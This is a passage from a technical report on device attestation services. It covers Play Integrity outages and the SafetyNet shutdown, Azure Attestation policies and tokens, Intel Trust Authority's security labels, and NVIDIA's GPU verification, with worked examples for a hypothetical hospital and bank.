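Setup failed again in 2026, when a Google Home update left some people unable to set up older devices for weeks, until version 4.26 fixed the problem (Keverenge, 2026, *Google finally brings some relief to older Chromecast owners*). The cause may not have been a certificate, but owners were again unsure whether Google had made a mistake or stopped supporting their devices.

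All the rejections in March 2025 were false rejections, since nobody had tampered with the devices and their keys had not leaked. The expired certificate unintentionally had the same effect as revoking the key of an entire product line.

### Outages of Play Integrity

Online verdict services can also go down. Google's *All incidents reported for Play Integrity API* is a public history of the service's problems, which have lasted from a few minutes to two weeks. Google's *Incident affecting Play Integrity API* (2024) records one that began early on Friday 24 May and lasted 51 hours and 45 minutes. Google's *Incident affecting Play Integrity API* (2025) records a shorter one on 18 August that lasted an hour and 40 minutes. IncidentHub's outage-tracking page, *Google Play*, lists one of about six minutes on 1 September 2026.

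The longest of these incidents lasted a little over 15 days, from 23 June to 8 July 2026, according to *Incident affecting Play Integrity API* (2026), a copy of Google's notice on another tracking site, Pingoru. Pingoru classes the incident as minor. Affected users could still reach the service, but they saw errors, long delays or other unexpected behaviour.

Google's first update in that notice is dated 2 July, nine days after the incident began. A developer whose app began getting errors on 25 June would have had no announcement to explain them, and might have spent a week looking for a fault in the app.

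The listed durations can also be too short. Pingoru's *Incident affecting Play Integrity API* (2025) lists a problem as lasting an hour and 46 minutes, from late on 11 September to 01:27 UTC the next morning. But in an update timed at 06:55, Google said the service was back for some users and it expected to restore it for the rest soon. If the times are right, some users waited more than seven hours.

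A partial failure is harder to handle than a complete one. Suppose that a fifth of requests fail at random. If an app tries up to three times, the chance that all three attempts fail is

$$0.2^3 = 0.008,$$

or less than 1%, and most users notice only a delay. But if the same fifth of phones fail every time, retrying helps nobody. The developer sees a 20% error rate in both cases at first, and has to look at which phones are failing to tell them apart.

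### Running out of requests

A developer who exceeds the daily request limit can lose verdicts even while Google's service is working normally. Play Integrity, like SafetyNet before it, allows 10,000 requests a day by default. MacDonald and Herwig note that an app has to be available on Google Play before its developer can ask for more. Developers who distribute an app only through other channels can use the service, but they appear to be limited to the default.

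The limit of 10,000 verdicts a day is easy to reach. An app with 4,000 users who each log in three times a day needs 12,000 verdicts if it requests one at every login, so the last 2,000 logins of the day get an error. To the developer this looks like an outage that starts every evening, but it won't appear on Google's status page because it affects only one app.

Quotas may also let attackers cause an outage. If an app lets everyone in after its quota runs out, an attacker who can generate thousands of requests may be able to disable the check for the rest of the day. Google could make this difficult by limiting how many requests a single phone can make, but the developer would still benefit from watching for sudden jumps in usage.

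When hardware-backed evidence is missing, Google issues a temporary verdict based on weaker evidence, which spares developers from handling that failure. But Google then decides how much weaker the evidence can be, and the acceptable level may differ between a banking app and a puzzle game.

### How Google closed SafetyNet

In Google's *Discontinuing the SafetyNet Attestation API* (2022), posted on 7 June 2022, the company told developers that it would replace SafetyNet with Play Integrity in three stages:

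1. From June 2022, developers could start moving to Play Integrity, and SafetyNet would keep working for everyone.
2. From 30 June 2023, SafetyNet would work only for older versions of apps whose developers had already moved. Other apps would get an error.
3. From 30 June 2024, SafetyNet would stop working for all apps.

The second stage existed because releasing a new version of an app does not move every copy to the new service. Some people take months to install updates, and until then their copies keep calling the old service. Google counted a developer as having moved once any version of the app called Play Integrity in real use, and then kept SafetyNet running for copies that people had not yet updated.

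The final date slipped by seven months. Google's *[Reminder] SafetyNet Attestation API support ending* (2024), sent on 18 November, gave it as 31 January 2025 and ruled out extensions. Developers had more than two and a half years from the first announcement, but the reminder came only 74 days before that date.

Google called SafetyNet and Play Integrity "conceptually similar" and said the move to Play Integrity was straightforward for developers who already had a strategy against abuse. Developers still had to change the app to call the new service, and change the server to handle encrypted tokens where it had previously checked a signature. They also had to rewrite rules based on SafetyNet's two booleans to use Play Integrity's labels. They then had to persuade users to install the new version of the app, because the old version could no longer get a verdict.

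After the shutdown, any call to SafetyNet would fail with status code 7, named NETWORK_ERROR in Google's software. The name was an unfortunate choice because it suggests a brief loss of connection. An app written to carry on without a verdict when the network was down would now do so for every user, permanently. Nobody would complain, because everything would seem to work. An app that refused service on a network error would have locked everyone out, which is much worse for customers, but the developer would have found out within hours.

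### Apps that kept the dead check

About ten weeks after the shutdown, MacDonald and Herwig collected the 125,421 apps for AttestLens from AndroZoo, a large archive of Android apps at the University of Luxembourg. To find out which apps used SafetyNet or Play Integrity, they built small sample apps, some with one of the services and some with neither. They compiled these with and without obfuscation and looked for text that survived obfuscation. They then searched the collected apps for the same text.

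Roughly nine apps in ten contained neither service. Among the rest, many still contained only SafetyNet, which no longer worked. The percentages in the last column follow from the study's counts:

| Category | Apps examined | Apps with either service | Of those, only SafetyNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a million downloads | 69,312 | 9,212 | 30.3% |
| Banking | 12,847 | 1,326 | 75.8% |
| Cryptocurrency | 4,371 | 414 | 77.3% |
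| Government | 814 | 104 | 84.6% |
| Games | 20,000 | 997 | 75.0% |
| Random sample | 20,000 | 1,830 | 78.3% |

The popular apps did much better than the others. Their developers probably have more staff and more to lose. MacDonald and Herwig likewise suggest that apps with more users earn more and that their developers therefore value security more.

The 75.8% for banking is the most worrying figure, since it represents 1,005 apps. The researchers classed an app as banking if its internal name contained "bank", and only two of the 59 they checked turned out to be something else. But this method misses banks whose apps have other kinds of names, and it counts a tiny lender's app the same as one with millions of customers. The figure therefore doesn't show that three-quarters of bank customers were using an app with a check that no longer worked.

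For the government apps, most of which came from US publishers, the researchers also examined older versions to see what each developer had done about the shutdown. They found that 90 apps still contained SafetyNet without Play Integrity, seven had removed SafetyNet without replacing it, and nine had moved to Play Integrity. (Their count of the latest versions gives 88 for the first group, and they don't explain the small difference.)

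Many of these developers may not have made any decision about SafetyNet. More than half of the government apps had not been updated in over two and a half years, so their last versions date from before about October 2022, only a few months after Google's first announcement. MacDonald and Herwig also wrote to the developers of more than 110 apps, mostly government ones, about security problems they had found, and fewer than 5% replied.

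### What the leftover code can prove

MacDonald and Herwig infer that the banking apps with only SafetyNet either did not rely on it for anything essential or were built to fail open. An app that needed a SafetyNet verdict for every login and failed closed would have locked out its customers after January 2025.

This is reasonable, but the researchers used static analysis, which examines an app's code without running it. It shows that the code is present but not that the app uses it. The researchers acknowledge that some apps may contain old code that nothing calls, or a library that a developer included and never used. An app with leftover SafetyNet code may have stopped requesting verdicts years before the shutdown, in which case it neither failed open nor failed closed.

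Some of the apps might also have failed closed and stopped working. If such an app had few users and its developer had abandoned it, it could have stayed in the archive unrepaired.

The other half of the check is even harder to see, because in a well-designed app the developer's server decides what to do when there is no verdict, and that decision does not appear in the app's code. To find out how many apps failed open, a researcher would have to block verdicts on a test phone, try to log in to a few hundred of these apps, and record what happened. Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to this in their SafetyNet study, but they tested only 62 apps, and did so before the shutdown.

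### Checks inside other companies' code

Some developers depend on a verdict service without choosing to. Most apps include libraries, which are ready-made code for tasks such as logging in or showing advertisements, and a library can request its own verdicts.

MacDonald and Herwig decompiled the apps that appeared to contain Play Integrity, turning them back into something close to readable source code, and confirmed that 7,323 contained it. Play Integrity appeared only in third-party code in 2,393 of these apps (about a third), only in the developer's own code in 341, and in both in 4,589.

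In 672 of the 2,393 apps, the researchers found Play Integrity's library but no code that called it, so an outage would presumably not affect them. In the other 1,721, only third-party code could request a verdict. According to the paper's introduction, most references to Play Integrity are solely in third-party packages, but the paper's counts support the weaker claim that third-party code is involved in most of the apps.

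Google published the most common of these libraries. Firebase Authentication, which developers use to handle logins, accounted for 3,880 apps, and reCAPTCHA for more than 2,000. Others came from companies that measure or sell advertising, such as AppsFlyer and AdJoe, and from Ticketmaster and Visa. In many cases the check mainly protects the library maker's servers, and the app benefits only if it relies on the library for something important, such as logging in.

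Suppose a small shop's app uses an outside login library that requests a Play Integrity verdict, and the shop's developer has never heard of Play Integrity. If Google's service fails, the shop's customers may be unable to log in, and the developer will have no reason to check the service's status page. The library's maker has decided whether the login fails open or closed, and the shop may be unable to change that. If Google shuts down Play Integrity, as it did SafetyNet, the shop will need a new version of the library and will then have to get its customers to update the app.

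### Choosing what to do without a verdict

In 2017, Rodriguez, Mulliner and Kozyrakis all advised developers to plan for missing SafetyNet verdicts, while Google's documentation told them to suspect an attacker. Both pieces of advice make sense, because an attacker can easily suppress one phone's verdict but would find it much harder to suppress every phone's.

A relying party can treat a missing verdict as more suspicious on a normal day than during an outage. Suppose that a bank gets 20,000 login attempts an hour. On a normal day, 200 arrive without a verdict, and 20 of those come from attackers who are blocking the check. One in ten missing verdicts is then an attack, so the bank has good reason to ask for further proof of identity. If Google's service fails completely, all 20,000 attempts arrive without a verdict. Only one in a thousand is now an attack, and refusing them all to stop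 the 20 attackers would turn away 19,980 customers.

The calculation assumes that attackers don't react to an outage, but they can learn of one from Google's status page. If an outage attracts another 2,000 attempts from attackers, attackers account for about 9% of all attempts, nearly as high as their share of attempts with missing verdicts on a normal day. The bank could limit the damage by letting customers see their balances and pay people they have paid before, while holding back large transfers to new recipients until verdicts return. The hospital from the earlier example might let a nurse open the files of patients on her ward without a verdict and review the access afterwards, since a delay could harm someone.

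Many apps also have other checks to fall back on. Of the 6,281 apps that MacDonald and Herwig found calling Play Integrity, 94.2% contained at least one other protection, usually a search for signs of rooting or debugging tools. These checks run on the phone and work during an outage, although a capable attacker can defeat them, as developers learned before SafetyNet. Banking apps that did not call Play Integrity had fewer such protections. About 52% of them looked for signs of rooting, compared with 86% of the banking apps that did call it.

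A rule for outages should also have a time limit. A bank can sensibly let customers in for an afternoon when it cannot reach Google, but after SafetyNet closed, the same rule would have switched off the check permanently. The bank could make the rule lapse after 48 hours unless somebody renews it. During the May 2024 incident, an employee might have had to renew it once. After the shutdown, the bank would have discovered by 2 February 2025 that it was running without a check.

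None of these rules for missing verdicts would have helped the Chromecast owners, because the apps did receive a verdict, which was that the device could not be trusted. To catch this kind of mistake, a relying party has to watch for a sudden rise in failures, especially among devices of a single model. It also needs a way to override the check quickly. If the rule is on a server, as Mulliner and Kozyrakis advised, an employee can change it in minutes. The Chromecast check was inside apps on millions of phones, so nobody could switch it off from one place.

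## Microsoft Azure Attestation: the customer writes the rule

A developer who uses Play Integrity can choose which label to require, but Google decides what each label means. Azure Attestation, the verdict service in Microsoft's Azure cloud, lets the customer decide much of what a verdict means by uploading a file of rules called a policy. The service applies the policy to each device's evidence and returns a signed result, called a token. Microsoft still sets some conditions, and it often owns the machines that the service evaluates.

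Microsoft lists two main kinds of hardware that the service can check. One is the Trusted Platform Module, the security chip that records how a PC or server started. The other is the trusted execution environment, such as Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) or AMD's SEV-SNP. SGX isolates part of a program in an enclave. SEV-SNP isolates a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. Azure sells virtual machines protected this way as "confidential" virtual machines.

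### From evidence to token

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example moves its records program into an SGX enclave on an Azure server. It wants to send the key that decrypts patient files only to a genuine enclave running that program. The enclave is the attester, Azure Attestation is the verifier, and the hospital is the relying party. Microsoft describes the exchange roughly as follows:

1. The program in the enclave creates a key pair and puts a hash of the public key into its evidence, which the hardware signs along with the program's measurement.
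2. Other software on the server sends the evidence to Azure Attestation.
3. The service checks that the signature traces back to Intel, that the server meets Azure's minimum security version, and that the evidence satisfies the hospital's policy.
4. If everything passes, the service returns a token that includes the enclave's public key. Otherwise it returns an error.
5. The hospital checks the signature on the token, encrypts the secret with the enclave's public key, and sends it.

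Only the enclave has the matching private key, so someone who copies the token on the way can't read the secret.

According to a Microsoft FAQ, a token is valid for eight hours and customers cannot change this. But Microsoft's *Claim sets* describes a setting for how long security-chip tokens are valid, with a default of one day and a maximum of one year.

### A policy for two laptops

The service first turns the evidence into "incoming claims", which are named values such as secureBootEnabled. The policy's authorization rules then use these claims to permit or deny the request. If those rules permit it, the issuance rules can add "outgoing claims" to the token.

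Suppose the hospital also wants to check its staff laptops. It cares about secure boot, which lets only trusted software start, and about boot debugging, which can be used to get around secure boot. The policy below is hypothetical but follows the format in Microsoft's *How to author an attestation policy*:

| In plain words | In the policy file |
|---|---|
| Use version 1.0 of the policy language. | `version=1.0;` |
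| Let a laptop through if secure boot is on | `authorizationrules { [type=="secureBootEnabled", value==true, issuer=="AttestationService"]` |
| and boot debugging is off. | `&& [type=="bootDebuggingDisabled", value==true, issuer=="AttestationService"] => permit(); };` |
| Give each laptop that gets through a security level of 100. | `issuancerules { => issue(type="SecurityLevelValue", value=100); };` |

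The "issuer" part ensures that the rule uses values that the service itself read from the evidence. Two laptops now ask for a token:

| | Laptop A | Laptop B |
|---|---|---|
| secureBootEnabled | true | true |
| bootDebuggingDisabled | true | false |
| Authorization rules | Permit | No rule permits it |
| Result | Token with a SecurityLevelValue of 100 | Error and no token |

Laptop B fails because a technician left debugging on. If the hospital decides this doesn't matter, it can delete the second condition without asking Microsoft. A bank using Play Integrity cannot edit Google's definition of the device label to admit GrapheneOS users.

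Customers who write their own rules can also make mistakes in them. The first sample policy in Microsoft's guide permits a request if there is a secureBootEnabled claim, without requiring its value to be true. Taken literally, the policy would also let through a laptop with secure boot off. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* describes one rule as checking a program's signer "or" its exact measurement, but the code requires both.

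The effect of a check also depends on where the customer puts it. Microsoft's *Policy version 1.2*, which describes a newer version of the language, explains that authorization rules can make attestation fail but issuance rules cannot. If the hospital moved its debugging check to the issuance rules, laptop B would get a validly signed token containing the value "false". A server that checked only the signature would let the laptop in, much as some apps accepted a failing SafetyNet answer.

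Customers also have to keep their policies up to date. A policy can identify an enclave's program by a hash of the program itself (MRENCLAVE) or a hash of its author's public signing key (MRSIGNER). Microsoft recommends MRSIGNER because even a small edit to the program changes MRENCLAVE. But if the author switches to a new signing key, the customer has to add the new MRSIGNER value to the policy before enclaves start running the newly signed program, or sound enclaves will fail attestation.

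### Reading a token

Microsoft's *Examples of an attestation token* includes one for a confidential virtual machine on AMD hardware. These are its most informative lines, with long values shortened:

| Line in the token | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `"iat": 1649941220` | The service issued the token at 13:00:20 UTC on 14 April 2022. |
| `"exp": 1649970020` | The token expires exactly eight hours later. |
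| `"x-ms-attestation-type": "sevsnpvm"` | The evidence comes from a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP. |
| `"x-ms-compliance-status": "azure-compliant-cvm"` | Microsoft considers this a compliant Azure confidential virtual machine. |
| `"x-ms-policy-hash": "LTPRQQju..."` | This is the hash of the policy that the service applied. |
| `"secure-boot": true` | Secure boot is on. |
| `"vmUniqueId": "AE5CBB2A..."` | This identifies the individual virtual machine. |
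| `"x-ms-sevsnpvm-idkeydigest": "38ed94f9..."` | This is the hash of the key that identifies who signed the machine's starting firmware. |
| `"x-ms-sevsnpvm-is-debuggable": false` | Nobody can use AMD's debugging feature to inspect the machine. |
| `"x-ms-sevsnpvm-launchmeasurement": "04a170f3..."` | This is the measurement of what the machine loaded at launch. |
| `"x-ms-sevsnpvm-microcode-svn": 40` | The processor's microcode, its lowest-level software, has security version 40. |
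| `"x-ms-sevsnpvm-reportdata": "99dd4593..."` | This value ties the machine's settings and public key to the hardware's signed report. |

The compliance line is the closest thing here to a Play Integrity label. Microsoft's list of claims doesn't define it, and a Microsoft guide to releasing keys explains only that the service can confirm that a machine is "a compliant Azure confidential virtual machine". Microsoft therefore keeps the rule behind the label. But a relying party that finds the label too vague can use the measurements and version numbers in the same token.

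In the guide, the relying party is Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing secret keys. It can release a key only if the token comes from a particular Azure Attestation address and has the type "sevsnpvm" and the status "azure-compliant-cvm". Microsoft's other examples are stricter. One specifies a single virtual machine, and another requires an enclave's signer, exact measurement and minimum security version. Microsoft's sample program, by contrast, prints only "true" or "false" unless the user asks for the full token.

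The policy hash lets a relying party find out which customer-written rule the service applied. Anyone with the text of the policy can compute

$$\text{policy hash} = \mathrm{B}\big(\mathrm{SHA256}(\mathrm{B}(\text{policy text}))\big),$$

where B converts data to a web-safe text format, and compare the result with the token. If an administrator quietly replaces the hospital's policy with one that permits everything, the hash will change. A relying party that doesn't have the policy text sees only a meaningless string, though, so the policy's author has to share it.

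The hash also covers only the customer's policy, so it would presumably stay the same if Microsoft changed what "azure-compliant-cvm" requires. SGX tokens are better in this respect because they also include hashes of the Intel security data the service used.

This openness reduces secrecy. The sample token reveals the exact launch measurement and identifies the individual machine. A hospital checking its own machine would not mind, but a regulator who was not supposed to learn a chip's firmware version could not receive such a token unedited.

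### Who chooses the minimum security version

When Intel fixes a security flaw in SGX, it publishes a new baseline, a set of minimum versions for a server's processor and supporting software. Microsoft's *Trusted Hardware Identity Management* describes the separate service that stores this data and defines Azure's own baseline. Azure Attestation uses Microsoft's default baseline unless the customer chooses another.

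Azure Attestation's default TCB baseline can be old. Microsoft's *Custom TCB baseline enforcement for SGX attestation (preview)* gives the default as baseline 10, from November 2020, but also lists newer ones up to baseline 15, from February 2023. Microsoft says the default may lag behind Intel's so that customers who need more time to install updates don't suddenly fail attestation.

Suppose a Linux server runs version 2.13.3 of Intel's SGX platform software. It can pass baseline 10, which requires at least version 2.9, and baselines 11 and 12, which require 2.13.3, but it would fail baselines 13 to 15, which require 2.17. As with Google's strong label, no single minimum suits every relying party.

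Azure's customers can choose their own baseline by naming it in their policy. They can pick a newer one, or keep an older one until they have installed their updates. A customer who uses one of Microsoft's shared instances first has to set up its own instance. Customers who don't name a baseline get Microsoft's choice, and some may not know they could choose.

In August 2024, one customer found by accident that Microsoft was supplying Intel security data issued in February 2023, with an expiry date in March 2023 (Malepati, 2024, *Expired SGX Attestation Collateral from Azure THIM*). Intel's own server was supplying data issued that same day. The reply, which cited Microsoft's internal team, said this was intentional because Microsoft's default was 14, while Intel's latest was 16. It did not explain why the data had passed its expiry date. Microsoft's documentation gives the default as 10,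 not 14. The reply indicated that the default depends on the processor model, which may explain the discrepancy.

### Microsoft judging its own machines

If the hospital rents a confidential virtual machine, Microsoft owns the server, supplies the firmware that starts the machine, and usually verifies the evidence. Customers buy confidential computing largely to avoid trusting the cloud provider with their data, so they have good reason to question the provider's verdicts on its own machines.

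Microsoft's answer is to run the important parts of the verifier inside an SGX enclave, including the code that evaluates policies and signs tokens. It says this keeps Microsoft "operationally out of trusted computing base", meaning that customers shouldn't have to trust its staff. The hospital can check this in three steps:

1. The certificate for the key that signs tokens contains evidence from the verifier's own enclave. The hospital checks that this evidence comes from genuine SGX hardware.
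2. It checks that the evidence contains a hash of the key that signed the token, so that the token must have come from that enclave.
3. It compares the enclave's MRSIGNER value with the one Microsoft uses, which it can get by filing a support request.

The first two steps rely on Intel's hardware, so an employee who tried to sign false tokens on an ordinary server would fail them. The third step is much weaker. MRSIGNER identifies the signing key, so a match shows that Microsoft signed the verifier's code but not what the code does. MRSIGNER would be the same if Microsoft signed a version that passed every device.

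MRENCLAVE would identify the exact code, but that doesn't help much either. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a study of confidential virtual machines at the largest cloud providers, that the verifier is closed source, so customers can't rebuild it to check the measurement. They can only compare the measurement with a value that Microsoft supplies. This is the "secret program" case that Imamura described. Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that customers have to trust Microsoft implicitly.

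The hospital could also replace the verifier. Eisoldt and colleagues note that Azure Attestation is optional for these virtual machines, so another party can collect and check the evidence. But when they examined Azure's AMD machines, the firmware and the software layer between the virtual machine and the hardware were also closed source. That layer contains the machine's virtual security chip, and Microsoft issues the certificate for the chip's attestation key. Anjuna's *Attestation verification configuration* describes an outside verifier that recognises Azure machines by the same kind of key hash as the idkeydigest line in the sample token. Anjuna adds new hashes to its list when Microsoft shares them. Replacing the verifier therefore removes one of Microsoft's roles, but Microsoft still vouches for the evidence and supplies the reference values.

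For some products, the customer can't replace the verifier. Microsoft's *Configure attestation for Always Encrypted using Azure Attestation* says that SGX enclaves in Azure SQL Database must use Azure Attestation. Azure Attestation does not support SGX machines outside Azure, so every SGX enclave it checks is in Microsoft's own cloud.

Eisoldt and colleagues also found a problem with freshness. Azure's virtual machine obtains the AMD hardware report when it starts and stores it. The hospital can have its nonce included in the token, but not in that report. A token issued this morning may therefore rely on a month-old hardware report, although the virtual security chip can provide newer measurements to anyone who trusts it.

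Microsoft's competitors have some of these problems too. Amazon publishes the source code of its machines' firmware, so customers can check the firmware measurement, and it leaves verification to them. But it modifies the customer's operating system image with a closed-source tool before launch, and the hardware report doesn't cover the operating system. Eisoldt and colleagues found that all the major providers they examined kept control of critical software that customers have to trust.

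Even if the software were fully open, the provider would still physically control the servers. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which proposes a way to show where a confidential virtual machine is running, treats the provider's software as potentially hostile but still assumes that nobody has physically tampered with the provider's machines. Running the verifier in an enclave does not remove the need for that assumption, because the enclave's processor is in one of Microsoft's buildings.

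### Flaws reported in 2025 and 2026

Azure Attestation's code is secret, so outsiders cannot review it as they can some of Microsoft's other software. In *Microsoft Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025), the security firm IOActive examined the published code of a different Microsoft service that also handles attestation data. IOActive considered the service robust but found a coding error that could have prevented it from validating attestation data correctly. Microsoft fixed the error. The assessment did not cover Azure Attestation, but it shows that a well-built service can contain a mistake in the code that checks evidence.

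In August 2026, Microsoft published two security notices, *CVE-2026-71331* and *CVE-2026-66802*, that reported flaws in Azure Attestation. Nine days later, it corrected both to say that the flaws were in Windows Device Health Attestation, a separate product.

On 9 June 2026, Microsoft published a spoofing flaw that affected Azure Attestation and could let an attacker pass off false information as genuine. According to the Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-45642*, Nick Peterson of the games company Riot Games helped to identify it. The attacker needed physical access to the machine and a high level of privileges on it, and Microsoft knew of nobody who had exploited it. The flaw scored 3.9 out of 10 for severity, although Microsoft rated it "Important" on its own scale.

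Microsoft fixed its side of the service without customers having to install anything. But it also announced that certain events in a machine's startup log were no longer trustworthy, and that customers whose policies relied on those events for security had to remove them from the policies. It told customers already using version 1.2 of the policy language that they didn't need to do anything. That advice is a little confusing, because version 1.2 also introduced custom searches of the startup log. A hospital that had written its own rules with these searches would have had to check whether the rules used any of the affected events.

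## Intel Trust Authority and NVIDIA's GPU verifier: chip makers judging their own chips

A hospital that rents a machine from Microsoft may not want Microsoft to judge the machine's integrity. If the machine has an Intel processor, the hospital can send the evidence to Intel Trust Authority instead. Intel opened this verdict service to the public in September 2023. Rao's launch announcement, *Intel® Trust Authority Attestation Service Now in General Availability*, described its purpose as separating the assessment of a machine from the company that provides it. But Intel is still judging processors that it made. NVIDIA likewise judges its own graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in AI.

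### What Intel offers

Trust Authority checks SGX enclaves and virtual machines protected by Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which isolates a whole virtual machine much as AMD's SEV-SNP does. It also checks security chips and NVIDIA GPUs. A customer can apply the same policy to machines in Azure, Google Cloud and its own building.

Intel calls Trust Authority a "neutral third-party verifier". That is fair with respect to the cloud provider, because Intel has no obvious reason to cover for a Microsoft employee who has tampered with a virtual machine. But Intel is not a third party when the service checks whether an Intel processor is sound. Trust Authority also still depends on the cloud providers, because it checks the firmware that starts a virtual machine against reference values that Google and Microsoft publish.

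Customers can audit any token that Trust Authority issues. The audit report contains evidence that the service's own software ran in SGX enclaves and that each enclave's measurement matched the one Intel expected. The audit has the same weakness as Microsoft's version, because Intel, the company under audit, supplies both the hardware and the expected measurements.

Intel still offered the service in mid-2026. It made the service free in June 2025 (Intel, 2025), two months after retiring an older SGX attestation service. Intel's *Create an account* (2026) lists paid support plans alongside a free one, which includes only email support during Pacific-time business hours. Customers in mainland China cannot use the service.

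Intel's service agreement, dated 12 June 2025, gives customers little protection (Intel, 2025). Intel provides the service "as is" and limits its total liability to $25,000 in most cases. It can change the service without notice and end the agreement for any reason with written notice. Unless Intel agrees otherwise, the service is not intended for uses where a failure could injure someone. Customers also need Intel's consent to publish benchmark results, so a researcher who measured the service's rate of false rejections might not be free to report it. The agreement also forbids uploading content in support of law enforcement, national security or foreign policy objectives, which matters for use by governments.

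### Six labels for a processor

Trust Authority compares each machine with Intel's latest baseline of minimum security versions and puts one of six labels in the token. The first two columns below follow Intel's *Attestation tokens and claims* (2026). The last two show the result under a policy that accepts only "UpToDate" and under a more lenient sample policy from Intel's *Platform TCB*.

| Label | Meaning | Strict policy | Intel's sample policy |
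|---|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | The machine has the latest updates, and no known security advisory applies. | Pass | Pass |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The machine has the latest updates, but some flaws need changes to the customer's own software. | Fail | Pass |
| ConfigurationNeeded | The machine has the latest updates, but some flaws need a change to hardware settings. | Fail | Pass |
| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Both of the above apply. | Fail | Pass |
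| OutOfDate | The machine lacks the latest updates. | Fail | Pass during a grace period |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | The machine lacks the latest updates and also needs a change to hardware settings. | Fail | Pass during a grace period |

Some software that checks Intel's evidence also recognises a "Revoked" status, for platforms whose signing keys Intel has invalidated after a compromise. Trust Authority's list does not include it, presumably because the service rejects such evidence outright.

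The relying party has to decide what to do about the middle labels. "SWHardeningNeeded" means the hospital has to check whether its own program contains the necessary defences, which Intel can't know. "ConfigurationNeeded" can be less serious than it sounds. Intel gives the example of a fully patched machine that gets this label because it has hyper-threading on, which lets one processor core work on two tasks at once. A hospital that doesn't share the processor with anyone might accept that risk.

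A label can also get worse without any change to the machine. Trust Authority applies a new baseline as soon as Intel publishes it, but a cloud provider needs time to update thousands of servers. Until then, sound and well-run machines are labelled "OutOfDate", and the hospital can't install the missing firmware itself because it doesn't own the server. Intel calls labels other than "UpToDate" relatively common after a new baseline. Microsoft chose a default baseline for Azure Attestation that lags behind Intel's, so the same SGX server could pass Azure's default check and be "OutOfDate" according to Intel on the same day.

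### From a label to pass or fail

As with Azure Attestation, customers write their own policies. Besides the label, Intel's sample policies use the date of the baseline the machine meets, the current date, and the identifiers of the security advisories that affect the machine.

The lenient policy in the table accepts an out-of-date machine for seven months after its baseline date. Intel (2026) gives a sample token from 16 June 2026 for a machine labelled "OutOfDate", with a baseline date of 14 May 2025. The machine's grace period ended on 14 December 2025, so the policy rejects it. If the hospital extended the period to 14 months, the machine would pass until 14 July 2026. The token also lists six advisories, and the hospital would be wise to read them before deciding how long the grace period should be.

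A comment in Intel's sample code incorrectly describes this policy as requiring a machine both to have an acceptable label and to be within the grace period. The code accepts a machine that meets either condition, which matches Intel's explanation in the text. A developer who believed the comment would think the policy was much stricter than it is.

Intel and Microsoft also respond differently when a device fails a policy. Azure Attestation returns an error if a device fails the authorization rules. By default, Trust Authority still issues a validly signed token and lists the failed policy in the field policy_ids_unmatched. The requester can set an option, PolicyMustMatch, to get no token in that case. If a developer moved from Azure to Intel without setting this option and kept a server that checked only the signature, the server would start accepting machines that had failed the policy.

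### How NVIDIA checks a GPU

The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service works in roughly four steps:

1. Software on the machine asks the GPU's driver for a signed report of the GPU's measurements and the certificates for the GPU's attestation key. The report contains a nonce.
2. The service checks the signature and the nonce, and confirms that the certificates lead back to NVIDIA and that NVIDIA has not revoked them.
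3. It fetches two signed files of reference values from another NVIDIA service. One is for the driver version and the other is for the version of the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU.
4. It compares the measurements with the reference values and returns a signed result.

For a relying party in a hurry, the result contains a single true-or-false value that covers every GPU in the request. It also has details for each GPU. The values below come from Intel's sample token, and the meanings from NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*:

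| Line in the result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `"measres": "success"` | The GPU's measurements match NVIDIA's reference values. |
| `"x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version": "590.48.01"` | This is the exact driver version. |
| `"x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version": "97.00.D9.00.35"` | This is the exact VBIOS version. |
| `"hwmodel": "GB100"` | This is the chip model. |
| `"ueid": "8372610945..."` | This identifies the individual GPU. |
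| `"secboot": true` | Secure boot is on. |
| `"dbgstat": "disabled"` | The GPU's debugging features are off. |

NVIDIA replaces the raw measurements with "success" but still discloses which versions the GPU runs. When a GPU failed, an earlier format also listed each mismatched measurement next to the value NVIDIA expected.

The relying party has good reason to want the version numbers, because NVIDIA's "success" means that the firmware is genuine, not that it is up to date. NVIDIA's service looks up the reference values for whatever version the GPU reports, so a GPU with old firmware that contains a known flaw should still get "success", provided the firmware is genuine and NVIDIA still vouches for the reference file. Intel's labels do show whether a machine has the latest fixes. A customer who wants only recent GPU firmware has to check the version numbers in its own policy. One of Intel's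 sample policies does this by requiring driver 590.48.01 exactly, so the customer would have to edit it after every driver update.

NVIDIA's current format might let a GPU's owner show somebody the summary and withhold the details, because the summary contains the overall result but only a hash of each GPU's details. NVIDIA would still see everything, but the recipient would learn only that every GPU had passed, not which versions they ran or how old those versions were.

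### Eight GPUs in one request

Suppose the hospital runs a diagnostic model on a rented machine with one TDX virtual machine and eight NVIDIA GPUs. The hospital wants to check all of this hardware before it sends the key that decrypts its patient scans. Intel recommends checking the processor and GPUs together because a GPU can't protect data by itself. The virtual machine controls what goes to the GPU and sets up the encrypted connection between them.

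1. Intel's software in the virtual machine collects evidence from the processor and a separate report from each GPU. It sends everything to Trust Authority in one request, which can cover at most eight GPUs.
2. Trust Authority checks the processor's evidence and forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA.
3. NVIDIA checks the eight reports and returns its signed result.
4. Trust Authority checks the certificate behind NVIDIA's signature, copies the result into its own token, applies the hospital's policy and signs the token.
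5. The hospital's server checks the token and, if satisfied, sends the key.

If seven GPUs pass and one fails, NVIDIA's overall result is false. A policy that checks only this value rejects the whole machine. But the details show which GPU failed, and Intel suggests the relying party can use them to decide whether to take that GPU out of service. The hospital could then remove it and attest the remaining seven.

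Requiring every GPU to pass makes false rejections more common. If each sound GPU had an independent 1% chance of failing by mistake, the chance that a sound machine with eight of them would fail is

$$1 - 0.99^8 \approx 7.7\%.$$

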